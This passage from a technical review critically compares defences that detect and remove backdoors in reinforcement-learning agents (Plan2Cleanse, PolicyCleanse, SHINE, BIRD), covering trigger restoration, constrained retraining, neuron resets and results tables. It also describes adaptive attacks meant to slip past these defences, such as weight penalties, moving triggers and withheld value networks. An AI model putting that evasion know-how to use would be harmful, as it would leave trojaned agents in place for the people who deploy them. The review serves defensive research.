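Chen, Chin and colleagues (2026) argue in *Plan2Cleanse* that a defender shouldn't have to change the network. Fine-tuning methods need the policy's weights or clean data, and a buyer may have neither, especially if the vendor only lets customers query the agent. Repeated updates over many episodes also take a lot of computation, especially for large pre-trained models.

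The objection about weights applies to PolicyCleanse because its cloning step changes the network, although its trigger search only needs to run the agent. The objection about clean data is weaker because the defender can generate ordinary games in the simulator, and Plan2Cleanse also needs a simulator.

Their alternative is to replace actions while the agent plays. When an opponent's move comes close to a known trigger, the method simulates about 500 short continuations from the current state, trying noisy variants of the agent's action, and plays the one with the highest predicted return. This is close to PolicyCleanse's relabelling, except that it looks only four or five steps ahead and doesn't update the agent's weights. In the MuJoCo games, each replaced action takes about 2,000 simulated steps. Replacing 25 actions therefore takes about 50,000 steps, which matches the number of state-action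 pairs on which Chen, Chin and colleagues retrained PolicyCleanse's agents. The defender must also run new simulations every time an opponent shows the trigger.

PolicyCleanse compares the two defences in the races with the trigger present. In the humanoid race, the trojaned agent won 34.7% of its games and a benign agent won 47.0%. Retraining raised the trojaned agent's win rate to 39.7%, closing about 41% of the gap, and replanning raised it to 53.3%, above the benign agent's rate. In the ant race, retraining did better, reaching 40.3% against 31.3% for replanning, a nine-point difference that the paper describes as slight.

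A humanoid that beats the benign agent must gain more from the planning than the removal of the backdoor. Thousands of simulated steps of lookahead would probably help a benign agent too, but the comparison doesn't include one with replanning.

The retrained agents may also have been at a disadvantage compared with those in the original tests. Guo and colleagues used 100,000 ordinary games for the humanoids. Even at only ten steps per game, that would be a million state-action pairs, 20 times what PolicyCleanse received here. Chen, Chin and colleagues chose the smaller budget to match the simulation their own method uses. They may also have tested a somewhat different repair, since they describe PolicyCleanse as fine-tuning with an algorithm such as PPO, whereas Guo and colleagues used behaviour cloning on corrected actions. Their backdoor was also fairly mild, leaving the humanoid 12 points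 below a benign agent, while the trigger lowered the score of Wang and colleagues' humanoid runner by 37 points.

A third test used a simulated mobile phone network, where a trojaned controller assigns phones to base stations and sets their power. A benign controller delivered 12.1 GB/s. Replanning kept the rate above 11.5 GB/s even with backdoors that responded to their trigger only sometimes or rarely. Retraining with PolicyCleanse recovered less, and it fell further behind as the backdoor became less responsive, though these results are reported only in a plot. Its trigger search succeeded in 94.9% of runs for the most responsive backdoors, 48.4% for the middle group and 12.1% for the least responsive. The missing pseudo triggers probably explain much of the weaker repair, and a better search could supply them without abandoning retraining.

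Chen, Chin and colleagues point out that the returns from replanning could serve as training signals for the policy. This would amount to PolicyCleanse's repair with labels from a different search. It would also need access to the policy's weights, and they leave it for future work.

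## How SHINE retrains on a restored trigger

A defender who uses PolicyCleanse records the ordinary games in a simulator where the attacker can't interfere. Yuan, Guo and colleagues (2024) do without such a simulator in *SHINE*. In their setting, the owner has only the operating environment, where the agent already works, and the attacker can show the trigger there at any step. Their example is a self-driving car, for which a clean environment would be a simulation of real roads and traffic. Most owners couldn't build one, and if a specialist company released one, the attacker could get access to it too.

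The owner doesn't know what the trigger looks like or when it appears, but can run the agent and record how each episode ends. SHINE uses these records to fit a model that predicts an episode's total reward from its steps, then picks out the steps that contributed most to the failures. It then searches for the smallest set of input features that still makes the agent choose the same actions at those steps, and takes their average values as the restored trigger.

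### The retraining loop

SHINE repairs the policy by training alone, whereas BIRD also resets neurons. In each round, SHINE runs the current policy in the operating environment, records the states it visits, and compares each one with the restored trigger. For a patch, it measures how far the pixels the trigger covers are from their restored values, and puts the state in a clean set if the distance is above a threshold. For a trigger made of an opponent's moves, it compares the opponent's current action with the restored sequence. It then updates the policy with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that keeps each update small, using the true rewards from all the recorded states.

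The update should solve this problem:

maximise L(π̂) = η̂(π) + Σ_ŝ ρ̂(ŝ) Σ_a π̂(a | ŝ) · A(ŝ, a), subject to

- K̂ ≤ ε, where K̂ is the average of KL(π ‖ π̂) over all states in the operating environment
- K ≤ ε, where K is the average of KL(π ‖ π̂) over clean states.

Here π is the old policy and π̂ the new one, η̂(π) is the old policy's expected return in the operating environment, ρ̂(ŝ) is its discounted number of visits to state ŝ, and A is its advantage. The KL divergence, KL(π ‖ π̂) = Σ_a π(a | s) · ln(π(a | s) / π̂(a | s)), is zero when the two policies choose actions with the same probabilities in state s and grows as those probabilities diverge. Yuan and colleagues set ε to 0.01.

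L estimates the new policy's return from the states the old policy visited. The estimate becomes unreliable if the new policy behaves differently enough to reach other states, so the overall limit, K̂ ≤ ε, keeps the two policies close. The clean limit, K ≤ ε, stops the training from worsening clean play to improve triggered play.

The formula measures both limits from the same old policy. If that were the original trojaned policy throughout, the repair could hardly work. Suppose the agent takes the bad action with a probability of 95% on triggered screens, and the trigger appears on 10% of steps. Even if the policy didn't change on clean screens, an average divergence limit of 0.01 over all screens would allow a divergence of only 0.1 on triggered ones, which could lower the probability of the bad action only to about 79%. The clean limit would also be almost redundant, since an average of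 0.01 over all screens implies an average of at most about 0.011 over the 90% that are clean.

In the step-by-step version of the algorithm, Yuan and colleagues measure the clean divergence from the original policy. If they measure the overall divergence from the previous round's policy, as is usual with PPO, the agent can change a great deal on triggered screens over many rounds while its clean play stays close to the original policy's. They probably did this, because their repaired Pong agent chose its actions with almost the same frequencies on triggered and clean screens. The trojaned agent had strongly favoured the attacker's target action when the patch was present.

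### The guarantee of improvement

Yuan and colleagues claim two guarantees for this procedure. One is that the agent gets better in the operating environment, and they take it from *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015), the work that introduced this way of limiting updates. For any new policy,

η̂(π̂) ≥ L(π̂) − C · max KL(π ‖ π̂),

where the maximum is over states. If the new policy is the same as the old one, the divergence is zero and both sides equal η̂(π). Any policy that raises the right-hand side above that value must therefore have a higher true return.

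The inequality holds, but its constant C is very large. *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) gives C as 4γ/(1 − γ)² times the largest advantage, which is 39,600 times the largest advantage when the discount factor γ is 0.99. An update that reaches a divergence of 0.01 in some state then has a penalty of 396 times the largest advantage. The estimated gain can't exceed 100 times the largest advantage, because the discounted visits add up to 1/(1 − γ), or 100, so the bound can't guarantee that such an update is an improvement.

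Trust-region methods commonly have this problem, and *Trust Region Policy Optimization* replaces the penalty with a limit on the divergence to allow larger steps. SHINE does the same, limiting the average divergence instead of the maximum. This approximation works well in practice, but the proof doesn't cover it. Even a valid guarantee of improvement would be weak evidence that retraining removes the backdoor, because the operating environment mixes triggered and clean states, and an agent could raise its return just by playing better in the clean ones.

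### The guarantee for clean play

The other guarantee is specific to SHINE. Yuan and colleagues state as a theorem that

|η(π) − η(π̂)| ≤ C · max KL(π ‖ π̂),

where η is the return in the clean environment and the maximum is over clean states. If this were true, halving the KL divergence would halve the most that clean play could lose. A very small example shows that it isn't true. An agent makes one choice between an action with a reward of 1 and an action with a reward of 0, and the old policy picks each with a probability of 0.5.

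| New probability of the better action | Change in return | KL divergence | Change ÷ KL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.01 | 0.0002 | 50 |
| 0.501 | 0.001 | 0.000002 | 500 |
| 0.5001 | 0.0001 | 0.00000002 | 5,000 |

If the probability shifts by a small amount d, the return changes by d but the KL divergence is only about 2d². Their ratio is about 1/(2d), which grows without limit as d shrinks, so no fixed constant C can satisfy the theorem.

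The mistake is in the last step of the proof. Yuan and colleagues split the change in clean return into the estimated gain, Σ ρ Σ π̂ · A, and the error of that estimate. The trust-region bound limits the estimation error to a constant times the KL divergence. But the estimated gain depends directly on the differences π̂(a | s) − π(a | s), and the proof replaces these with a KL divergence without giving a reason. It cites *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017) for this part, but the bounds there use the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences in probability. In the example, the total variation distance is d, the same as the change in return.

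A correct version follows from Pinsker's inequality, which says that the total variation distance is at most √(KL/2). As *Easy Monotonic Policy Iteration* (2016) shows, the inequality also holds for averages over states, so the average KL divergence that SHINE limits is the right quantity to use. *Constrained Variational Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2022) writes out the resulting bound on the return as the sum of two terms:

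1/(1 − γ) · E[A] + 2γδ/(1 − γ)² · √(K/2).

E[A] is the old policy's average advantage for the new policy's actions, and δ is the largest size of that average in any state. The bound there is for the total cost an agent incurs, but the same mathematics applies to rewards, and *Embedding Safety into RL* (2024) gives it in both directions. If A_max is the largest absolute advantage, E[A] is at most 2 · A_max · √(K/2) in size and δ is at most A_max. Adding the terms gives

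|η(π̂) − η(π)| ≤ √2 · A_max / (1 − γ)² · √K.

In the one-step example, γ is 0 and A_max is 0.5, so a KL divergence of 0.0002 gives a bound of 0.01, which equals the change in return.

The original theorem holds if the old policy always takes the same action in a given state, because shifting a probability of d away from that action then produces a KL divergence of −ln(1 − d), which is never less than d. A nearly deterministic policy has the same problem as the 50–50 policy, but to a lesser degree. Lowering the probability of the better action from 0.99 to 0.989 changes the return by about 20 times the KL divergence, compared with 500 times for an equal change from 0.5.

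Because of the square root, the owner has to cut the limit to a quarter to halve the worst possible change in clean return. The bound is also too loose to be useful for a long game. With γ at 0.99 and a limit of 0.01, it allows a change of about 1,400 times the largest advantage, although the return can't change by more than 100 times that advantage. The limit would have to be below about 0.00005 for the bound to be tighter than this maximum.

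If the clean limit of 0.01 holds, then by Pinsker's inequality the repair shifts at most about 7 percentage points of probability between actions, averaged over clean states. The effect on the score depends on the game. In Pong, the repaired agent had a clean score of 0.734 with limits of 0.005 and 0.01, but only 0.333 with a limit of 0.05, less than half its score of 0.680 before the repair. Yuan and colleagues describe SHINE as insensitive to small changes in the limit. That is true of the two tighter limits, but loosening the limit to 0.05 would remove most of its protection of clean performance.

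### Results on trojaned agents

Yuan and colleagues tested SHINE on the TrojDRL patch in three Atari games, the Marnet patch in StarCraft teams trained with QMIX and COMA, and BackdooRL's standing-still trigger in three two-player games. The trigger appeared in the operating environment with a set probability at each step. They averaged each figure in the table over 1,000 rounds and repeated each experiment three times. They stopped every game after 2,000 steps, so their Breakout scores are much lower than those of Chen and colleagues.

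Yuan and colleagues also compared SHINE with direct retraining, which is PPO in the operating environment without a restored trigger or a clean limit, and with two versions of SHINE's retraining that use triggers from Neural Cleanse and FeatureRE. Those two methods reconstruct triggers in image classifiers, so Yuan and colleagues adapted them by treating each action as a class. The adaptation doesn't work for triggers made of an opponent's moves or for continuous actions, so the table has no results for these two versions in the two-player games. Each cell gives the score in the operating environment, then the score in the clean one.

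| Scenario | Before repair | Direct retraining | Neural Cleanse trigger | FeatureRE trigger | SHINE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | −0.010 / 0.680 | 0.032 / 0.286 | −0.102 / 0.136 | 0.124 / 0.293 | 0.728 / 0.734 |
| Breakout | 16.4 / 22.3 | 20.4 / 21.8 | 11.5 / 12.7 | 15.4 / 22.6 | 28.6 / 25.4 |
| Space Invaders | 108 / 685 | 639 / 723 | 294 / 302 | 403 / 704 | 833 / 835 |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 19.6% / 99.6% | 82.6% / 99.1% | 23.8% / 99.3% | 33.2% / 99.2% | 99.1% / 99.2% |
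| StarCraft, COMA | 62.0% / 96.3% | 88.9% / 96.9% | 21.9% / 97.3% | 23.9% / 96.9% | 92.3% / 97.0% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 17.9% / 49.8% | 27.8% / 38.4% | – | – | 48.2% / 49.5% |
| Sumo | 10.4% / 29.3% | 23.6% / 23.5% | – | – | 32.4% / 33.5% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 16.2% / 52.0% | 37.6% / 51.0% | – | – | 52.4% / 52.9% |

SHINE's recovery was at least 88% in all eight scenarios. The clean score never fell by more than 0.6%, and it rose in six scenarios. In Space Invaders it rose by 22%, so the retraining evidently improved the agent's ordinary play as well as removing the backdoor.

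Direct retraining did much better than the clean fine-tuning in earlier tests, since the agent now encounters the trigger. It recovered 92% of the loss in Space Invaders and nearly 80% for both StarCraft teams, but only 31% in You Shall Not Pass and 6% in Pong. It also reduced clean performance in several games, by 58% in Pong, 23% in You Shall Not Pass and 20% in sumo. Yuan and colleagues attribute this damage to differences between the operating and clean environments. That doesn't explain why the Pong agent hardly improved in the environment where it was retrained. PPO may have destabilised that agent, much as super-fine-tuning did in tests by Ma and colleagues.

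The gap between direct retraining and SHINE is sometimes smaller. Against the untargeted version of the TrojDRL attack in Pong, direct retraining reached 0.412 in the operating environment and 0.560 in the clean one, compared with 0.530 and 0.574 for SHINE.

### When the restored trigger is wrong

The same retraining with the trigger from Neural Cleanse did worse in the operating environment than direct retraining in all five scenarios where both ran. In the COMA team, it lowered the winning rate from 62.0% to 21.9%. Retraining with the FeatureRE trigger also did worse than retraining without a trigger in four of the five scenarios.

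The sorting step probably explains this. If the restored trigger is wrong, SHINE may put screens that contain the real trigger into the clean set. The clean limit then holds the agent to its old actions on those screens, which are the actions the attacker trained it to take. Clean screens wrongly sorted as triggered lose the protection of that limit. When Yuan and colleagues skipped the search for important steps and restored the Pong trigger from all the recorded states, the repaired agent scored 0.109 in the operating environment and −0.023 in the clean one. The clean score is much worse than the one after direct retraining.

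Yuan and colleagues rate each restored trigger by how closely it matches the attacker's, with 1 for a perfect match. In the three Atari games, Neural Cleanse scored between 0.22 and 0.30, FeatureRE between 0.93 and 0.96, and SHINE at least 0.997. But the score is a poor predictor of whether the repair works. FeatureRE scored 0.936 in Pong and the repair failed, while SHINE's trigger for the StarCraft teams also scored 0.936 and the QMIX team recovered almost completely. The repair depends on whether the states end up on the right side of the sorting threshold, and a few wrong pixels in the wrong part of the trigger may be enough to put them on the wrong side.

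Chance in training also affects the result. Yuan and colleagues repaired twelve Pong agents trojaned with patches of different shapes and sizes, and their scores in the operating environment ranged from 0.548 to 0.818. The lowest score came from an agent whose trigger, a 4 × 4 block, SHINE had restored almost perfectly, and the highest came from one whose 5 × 5 block it had restored slightly less accurately. This range is far wider than the ±0.027 reported for the Pong agent in the main test, so another owner's results could easily differ from the table by more than its error bars.

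Guo and Huang tested SHINE as a detector of triggered steps in three Atari games, where it ranked a random triggered step above a random clean one about 82% of the time. If SHINE sorted states this imperfectly during retraining, its clean set would contain many triggered screens. However, Guo and Huang had to adapt SHINE to score single steps. During retraining, SHINE compares nine pixels with a nearly perfect copy of the patch, which should be much more accurate.

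### Agents without a backdoor and episodes without clean states

An owner who applies SHINE may be repairing an agent that has no backdoor. Yuan and colleagues ran it on a clean agent in each of the eight scenarios, and the largest loss in the clean environment was 4.5%, in Breakout. The Pong and ant race agents lost about 1%. With losses this small, an owner can repair every suspect agent without first deciding which ones are trojaned. SHINE also ignores a restored patch that covers more than a set share of the input (5% is suggested), which should filter out many of the false triggers that a clean agent produces.

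In Breakout, an agent without a backdoor scored 27.5 in the clean environment but only 19.5 in the operating environment, not much more than the trojaned agent's 16.4. Most of the drop in score therefore came from something other than the backdoor, perhaps the patch disturbing the screen. SHINE's recovery in Breakout is over 200%, which mostly reflects how much better the agent learned to play with a patch on the screen.

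The clean limit requires clean states, which an attacker could withhold by showing the trigger all the time. SHINE then has to simulate clean states by masking out the restored trigger. In a test of this case, the Pong agent scored 0.805 in the operating environment and 0.705 in the clean one. The Breakout agent scored 30.3 and 20.4, with a loss of about 9% in clean performance. Yuan and colleagues attribute the loss to errors in the simulated states.

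Masking sets pixels to zero, so it would not work against a patch of zeros. Yuan and colleagues instead replaced the patch with average pixel values, and the Pong agent scored about 0.73 in both environments. When the patch was made of average values, they blurred the replacement, and the agent did equally well.

### A trigger that moves

SHINE looks for one fixed set of pixels, so a patch that appears in a different place each time should defeat it. Yuan and colleagues tried to implant such a backdoor in a Pong agent with the TrojDRL attack and failed, even after carefully tuning the training. The trigger lowered the agent's score by only 30.3% in the targeted version of the attack and 1.2% in the untargeted one. They conclude that a stronger attack would be needed, and suggest that SHINE could deal with one by computing a separate mask for each state and sliding the restored patch across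 the whole screen when sorting. The experiment shows that the attack is hard to carry out, but they didn't test whether the adapted SHINE can repair it.

Yu and colleagues come closer to a real test by training agents on a patch that moves clockwise through the four corners of the screen in four consecutive steps. SHINE restored 87.5% of these agents' lost performance, compared with 107% on average for ordinary attacks. Against an attack that keeps its false rewards within the normal range, it restored 72%. These numbers come from a paper that proposes a rival defence, which scored 98% and 109% in the same tests, but they are plausible. SHINE should still partly repair an agent when its restored trigger is incomplete, because it can learn from the true rewards.

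### Tests by other researchers

Yu and colleagues also report scores for SHINE against the ordinary attacks, but these are probably not an independent replication. Their clean Breakout scores for the unrepaired agent, direct retraining, SHINE and three other defences are all about 19.94 times those in Yuan and colleagues' table. In Space Invaders, the ratio is 1.054 for all six. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce such constant ratios, so Yu and colleagues appear to have rescaled Yuan and colleagues' results.

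*Beyond Training-time Poisoning* (2025) seems to include an independent test of SHINE. After SHINE, agents trojaned with TrojDRL had average returns of 20.9 in Pong (almost the maximum), 330 in Breakout and 545 in Space Invaders, where an ordinary PPO agent scores about 600. The paper doesn't report these agents' returns before the repair, but in its tests of the attack, the trigger cut returns by 88%, 53% and 73% respectively. SHINE therefore seems to work on the attack it was designed for, even when others test it. The paper also tested SHINE on a backdoor that the attacker plants by editing the weights of a finished policy. Agents with that backdoor had returns of −20.4 in Pong, 5 in Breakout and 190 in Space Invaders after SHINE.

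## How BIRD resets neurons and then retrains

SHINE's retraining worked with a nearly exact copy of the attacker's trigger and often failed with a poorer one. BIRD is meant for an owner whose restored trigger is only roughly right. Chen and colleagues first tried adding the restored trigger to the agent's observations in a clean environment and retraining the policy with the true rewards. The agent learned to play well when the restored trigger appeared, but the attacker's trigger still made it fail. Adding random noise to the restored trigger during training didn't solve the problem. Retraining removed the backdoor only when the two triggers were very similar, and it often lowered clean performance.

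The trigger BIRD finds can differ in shape and size from the attacker's because BIRD searches for any change to the observation that makes the agent choose the actions its value network rates highest. Penalties on large changes and scattered pixels steer the search towards small, dense patches.

Chen and colleagues found that the two triggers activate overlapping sets of neurons. From this overlap and the shortcut hypothesis, they reason that resetting the shared neurons should weaken the backdoor for both triggers.

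### A toy case

In an invented example, a network chooses between a good action and a bad one, and the good action leads by 3 points on clean screens. The attacker's trigger switches on neurons A, B and C, and the restored trigger switches on B, C and D. Each neuron adds 2 points to the bad action, so either trigger puts the bad action 3 points ahead and gives it a probability of 95%. Neuron D responds to a few pixels that the attacker's patch doesn't contain. Its output is three times that of B or C, and its outgoing weight is a third of theirs.

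Plain retraining on the restored trigger has to cancel the 6 points that B, C and D together add to the score. The gradient on a neuron's outgoing weight is proportional to the neuron's output, so each update changes D's weight three times as much as B's or C's. Since D's output is also three times as large, its contribution to the score changes nine times as much. Most of the correction is therefore made to D, which the attacker's trigger never switches on.

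| Trigger shown | A | B | C | D | Probability of the bad action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker's, before repair | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 95% |
| Restored, after plain retraining | 0 | 1.45 | 1.45 | −2.91 | 5% |
| Attacker's, after plain retraining | 2 | 1.45 | 1.45 | 0 | 87% |
| Attacker's, after a reset of B, C and D | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 27% |

Plain retraining fixes the agent's response to the restored trigger but leaves most of the backdoor in place. After the reset, the attacker's trigger can act only through neuron A, whose 2 points are too few to overturn a 3-point lead. With a clean lead of 1 point, A alone would still make the agent choose the bad action. Resetting B and C also removes anything useful they did on clean screens, which the agent then has to relearn.

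### The reset and the retraining

BIRD feeds the trojaned policy observations that carry the restored trigger and records the output of every neuron. It ranks the neurons by output and sets the values of the top 10 to 30 to zero. It then retrains the whole network, since Chen and colleagues wanted to leave the policy enough capacity to learn how to play when the trigger is present. The retraining problem is

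maximise η(π_φ, Δ), subject to KL(π_φ ‖ π′) ≤ ε₁.

Here π_φ is the policy in training, π′ is the original trojaned policy, Δ is the restored trigger, and η(π_φ, Δ) is the expected true return when Δ appears. BIRD optimises with PPO and periodically adds the restored trigger during training. It leaves some states clean and computes the KL divergence on those.

Chen and colleagues justify the KL limit with the same bound on lost clean return that SHINE uses, so the flaw in SHINE's proof applies here too. The limit is still useful, especially after a reset. Zeroing some of the most active neurons may damage ordinary play, and the limit then pushes the network to copy the original policy's action probabilities on clean states. The trojaned policy acts as a teacher for clean play, as in TMT, and the repaired agent tends to keep that policy's weaknesses, as with PolicyCleanse.

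To choose how many neurons to reset, Chen and colleagues look at how well each policy does in the first few iterations of retraining. They report that small changes in the number hardly affect the result. An owner who follows this procedure can check the return with no trigger and with the restored trigger, but not with the attacker's trigger, so the number that looks best may not be the best for removing the real backdoor.

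The effect of the reset also depends on which weights BIRD sets to zero. A neuron's incoming weights determine when it fires, and its outgoing weights carry its signal to the next layer. The gradient on the incoming weights includes the outgoing weights as a factor, and the gradient on the outgoing weights includes the neuron's output. If all of these weights and the neuron's bias are zero, both gradients are zero, so the reset removes the neuron permanently. If only the outgoing weights are zero, the neuron still detects the trigger, and training can reconnect it. Chen and colleagues write only that they reinitialise the selected neurons' values as zero, which fits either case.

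*Unified Neural Backdoor Removal with Only Few Clean Samples* (2024) describes a similar repair for image classifiers that avoids this problem. It gives the suspicious neurons small random weights, drawn from a range that keeps the size of the signals steady from layer to layer, and then retrains the network. Losing 20 neurons out of several hundred probably doesn't hurt a network's performance much, so the difference may have little effect on BIRD's scores.

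### Results in nine scenarios

Chen and colleagues repaired the same 45 trojaned policies they had used to test clean fine-tuning, five for each of nine scenarios. They again tested each repaired policy over 1,000 games, with the attacker's real trigger in every state of the triggered games. For the Atari games, the main results use the untargeted version of TrojDRL.

| Scenario | Clean, before → after | Triggered, before → after | Clean cost | Recovery |
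|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breakout | 298 → 320 | 8.0 → 269 | −7% | 90% |
| Space Invaders | 610 → 529 | 19 → 543 | 13% | 89% |
| Qbert | 13,488 → 13,389 | 150 → 12,694 | 1% | 94% |
| Seaquest | 1,719 → 1,741 | 146 → 1,686 | −1% | 98% |
| StarCraft, QMIX | 74.4% → 70.2% | 6.5% → 70.9% | 6% | 95% |
| StarCraft, COMA | 93.0% → 89.2% | 1.3% → 90.7% | 4% | 97% |
| You Shall Not Pass | 52.8% → 48.2% | 16.5% → 46.7% | 9% | 83% |
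| Sumo | 28.9% → 27.2% | 11.2% → 25.1% | 6% | 79% |
| Run to Goal (ants) | 49.7% → 44.2% | 22.5% → 43.1% | 11% | 76% |

BIRD recovered at least three quarters of the lost performance on every policy, whereas clean fine-tuning never recovered more than 8%. The lowest recoveries don't necessarily mean that much of the backdoor survived. The repaired ants won 43.1% of their games with the trigger and 44.2% without it, so the trigger barely affected them any more. Most of their missing performance is ordinary running skill lost during the repair. In Breakout, by contrast, the repaired agents played better than before on clean screens but scored 16% less when the patch appeared. Some of that gap may come from the patch disturbing the screen, since Yuan and colleagues' Breakout agent without a backdoor also scored less in an environment with the trigger.

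The fall in the clean Space Invaders score, from 610 to 529, could be chance. The five policies' scores had a standard deviation of 97 before the repair and 92 after it, so the drop is about 1.4 standard errors if the two sets of scores are independent. But the clean result fell in seven of the nine scenarios, including all five that Chen and colleagues measured by winning rate, so the repair probably does reduce clean performance somewhat.

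They also repaired Space Invaders agents trojaned with other triggers. With circular, triangular and larger square patches, the repaired agents scored between 501 and 629 when the trigger appeared. The worst result came from an attack that poisoned 40% of the training states instead of 10%. Those agents scored 428 with the trigger and 471 without it after repair. A more thoroughly trained backdoor may be harder to remove, or the heavier poisoning may have made these agents worse players from the start. The paper gives only the scores after repair for these variations, so we can't tell which explanation is right.

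Chen, Chin and colleagues, whose Plan2Cleanse replans actions during play, ran BIRD on their own trojaned Pong and Breakout agents. They ended each Pong game at the first point and each Breakout game after 550 steps, and showed the trigger in 25% of states in Pong and 20% in Breakout. In Pong, BIRD raised the triggered score from 0.033 to 0.960, a recovery of 96%, and lowered the clean score from 1.000 to 0.960. In Breakout, it raised the triggered score from 16.25 to 19.90, a recovery of 55%, and lowered the clean score by 13%, from 22.93 to 19.90.

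These results support BIRD in Pong and are less encouraging in Breakout. In each game, however, the triggered and clean scores after the repair are identical, down to the standard deviation, so they probably come from a single measurement. They therefore don't show whether the trigger still had any effect. Chen, Chin and colleagues also gave BIRD only about 30,000 steps of play to repair the Pong agent and 50,000 to repair the Breakout agent, to match their own method. Training an Atari agent usually takes millions of steps, and a longer repair might have restored more of the Breakout score.

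### Retraining without the reset

To test whether the reset matters, Chen and colleagues retrained the same policies without it in three scenarios, keeping everything else, including the KL limit. With the attacker's trigger present, the COMA team won 6.7% of its games, compared with 90.7% after the full repair. In You Shall Not Pass, the win rate was 29.5% without the reset and 46.7% with it. Retraining alone recovered 6% of the COMA team's loss and 36% of the loss in You Shall Not Pass. The COMA result is hardly better than the 5.3% the same teams reached after fine-tuning on clean states.

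The result for Qbert, the third scenario, is hard to interpret. The entry without the reset is printed as 0.0% ± 0.0%, although Qbert is measured by score, not winning rate. If it means a score of zero, retraining left all five agents worse than before the repair, when they scored 150. If it means a recovery of 0%, they stayed at about 150. Either result would favour the reset, but a spread of exactly zero over five policies looks like an error, so the ablation effectively provides evidence from only the other two scenarios.

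In those two, the benefit of the reset is far too large to be luck. Its size depends on how closely the restored trigger matches the real one. Yuan and colleagues' COMA team recovered nearly 80% of its loss through direct retraining, without a neuron reset, in an environment where the real trigger appeared. The team in Chen and colleagues' ablation saw only the restored trigger and recovered almost nothing. The two tests used different trigger schedules, but the contrast suggests that the restored trigger was a poor copy and that the reset made up for it. An owner with a nearly exact trigger may not need the reset, since SHINE recovers most of the lost performance without one.

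The reset can't fully make up for a poorly restored trigger. Chen and colleagues also applied BIRD's removal step to triggers restored by Neural Cleanse and Pixel, two methods built for image classifiers, and report that both combinations did worse than BIRD with its own trigger.

### Evidence for shortcuts

The ablation shows that resetting these neurons helps, but not why. Chen and colleagues think the reset cuts the shortcut between the trigger and the bad action. Alternatively, resetting any 20 busy neurons might damage everything the network has learned, and retraining would then restore only the behaviour needed in its training states. The KL limit brings back clean play, training on the true rewards produces the right response to the restored trigger, and nothing in the training rewards the attacker's behaviour. The backdoor could disappear this way even if it was spread across the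 whole network.

Resetting the same number of randomly chosen neurons would distinguish the two explanations. If random resets worked nearly as well, the choice of neurons would hardly matter. Another useful control would be to reset the neurons that are most active on clean screens. BIRD ranks neurons by their output when the restored trigger is present, so a neuron that fires strongly on every screen ranks high even if it has nothing to do with the backdoor.

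The overlap between the neurons most active under the two triggers has the same weakness. If the same 20 neurons were always the most active, even a harmless patch would produce a complete overlap. Ranking neurons by how much their output rises when the trigger appears would give a more convincing test, and probably a better list of neurons to reset.

Ma, Lin and colleagues (2026) give better evidence in *Angel or Demon* that backdoors occupy few neurons. They trained trojaned agents on nine control and robot tasks. When they compared the weights in one layer of a trojaned agent's network with those of an ordinary agent, they found that the attack had made a few weights much larger. They infer that the backdoor depends on a small number of weights, and that the neurons most closely tied to it matter little for clean play. In a typical case, the gradient from a triggered state was almost perpendicular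 to the gradients from clean states, which fits with the two behaviours using largely separate parts of the network.

The result was different when Ma, Lin and colleagues trained an agent with spectral normalisation, which rescales a layer's weights to limit how strongly the layer can amplify its input. The gradients from triggered and clean states then pointed in nearly the same direction. The researchers conclude that the backdoor had spread over more of the network and used the same pathways as clean play. In such an agent, resetting 10 to 30 neurons might leave much of the backdoor in place or remove a good deal of the agent's skill along with it. Whether a backdoor forms a shortcut may therefore depend on how the network was trained, which an owner who bought the policy may not know.

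Ma, Lin and colleagues also tested a form of neuron reset called ReDo, which helps networks keep learning by periodically resetting their least active neurons. It weakened the backdoors only mildly, which the researchers explain by noting that a small backdoor pathway can regrow quickly. This result is less worrying for BIRD, which retrains with true rewards. In the ReDo experiments, the attacker was still poisoning the training during the resets, so the false rewards trained the network to rebuild the pathway. ReDo also picks the neurons that are least active in ordinary play, whereas BIRD picks those that are most active when the trigger is present.

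### Attacks aimed at the reset

An attacker who knows about BIRD could try to keep the backdoor's neurons out of the top of the ranking. Chen and colleagues tested this in Space Invaders by penalizing large weights during the attacker's training to prevent extremely high neuron outputs. On five policies trained this way, BIRD raised the average triggered score from 170 to 512, a recovery of 83%, compared with 89% for the ordinary attack. The clean score fell from 582 to 563.

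This test isn't very demanding, but it does show that BIRD doesn't depend on extreme outputs. BIRD uses only the order of the neurons, which the penalty may hardly change, because it applies to all the policy's weights and so shrinks the neurons for clean play along with those of the backdoor. The attack was also weaker than the ordinary version, since the trigger left the agents with a score of 170 rather than 19. Chen and colleagues didn't test an attacker who penalises high outputs only on triggered states, or one who spreads the backdoor over more than 30 neurons.

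The other adaptive attack uses a trigger that changes shape and position from one state to the next. This kind of backdoor was hard to train, and the trigger reduced the agent's score only from 580 to 510 in the untargeted version and to 445 in the targeted one. BIRD can handle moving triggers in principle, because its search can produce a different patch for each state, but this attack was too weak to show whether the repair works.

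Yu and colleagues had more success with a patch that moves through the four corners of the screen, where BIRD recovered 74% of the lost performance. It recovered 82% for cooperating teams whose trigger is a sequence of actions by several agents, and 64% for an attack that keeps its false rewards within the normal range. For ordinary attacks, they report 88%, which is close to the average recovery in the table above. But they seem to have rescaled BIRD's original scores, as they did with SHINE's, so this isn't separate confirmation. The figures for the three harder attacks are more informative because Chen and colleagues' results don't cover those attacks.

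### When the value network is missing or swapped

The weakest of those results, the 64%, probably reflects BIRD's dependence on the value network. The trigger search looks for inflated predictions, and an attacker who uses smaller false rewards inflates them less. An attacker can also easily deliver the policy without a value network, since an agent doesn't need one to play, or attach one from an honest agent. The honest network has never learned from a false reward, so a search that uses it would look for changes to the screen that lead to good play. Chen and colleagues discuss extending BIRD to both cases, but they designed it for an owner who has the agent's own value network.

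The two-player games may indicate how BIRD performs with a less helpful value network, since BackdooRL's victims never receive a false reward for failing. BIRD had its three lowest recoveries on these agents. In You Shall Not Pass, its F1 score for telling trojaned policies from clean ones was only 0.667, where 1 is perfect. With five policies of each kind, that score means BIRD flagged at least one clean policy as trojaned. An owner who trusted that verdict would reset neurons in a clean agent, and Chen and colleagues' main results don't include how much this would harm the agent's performance.

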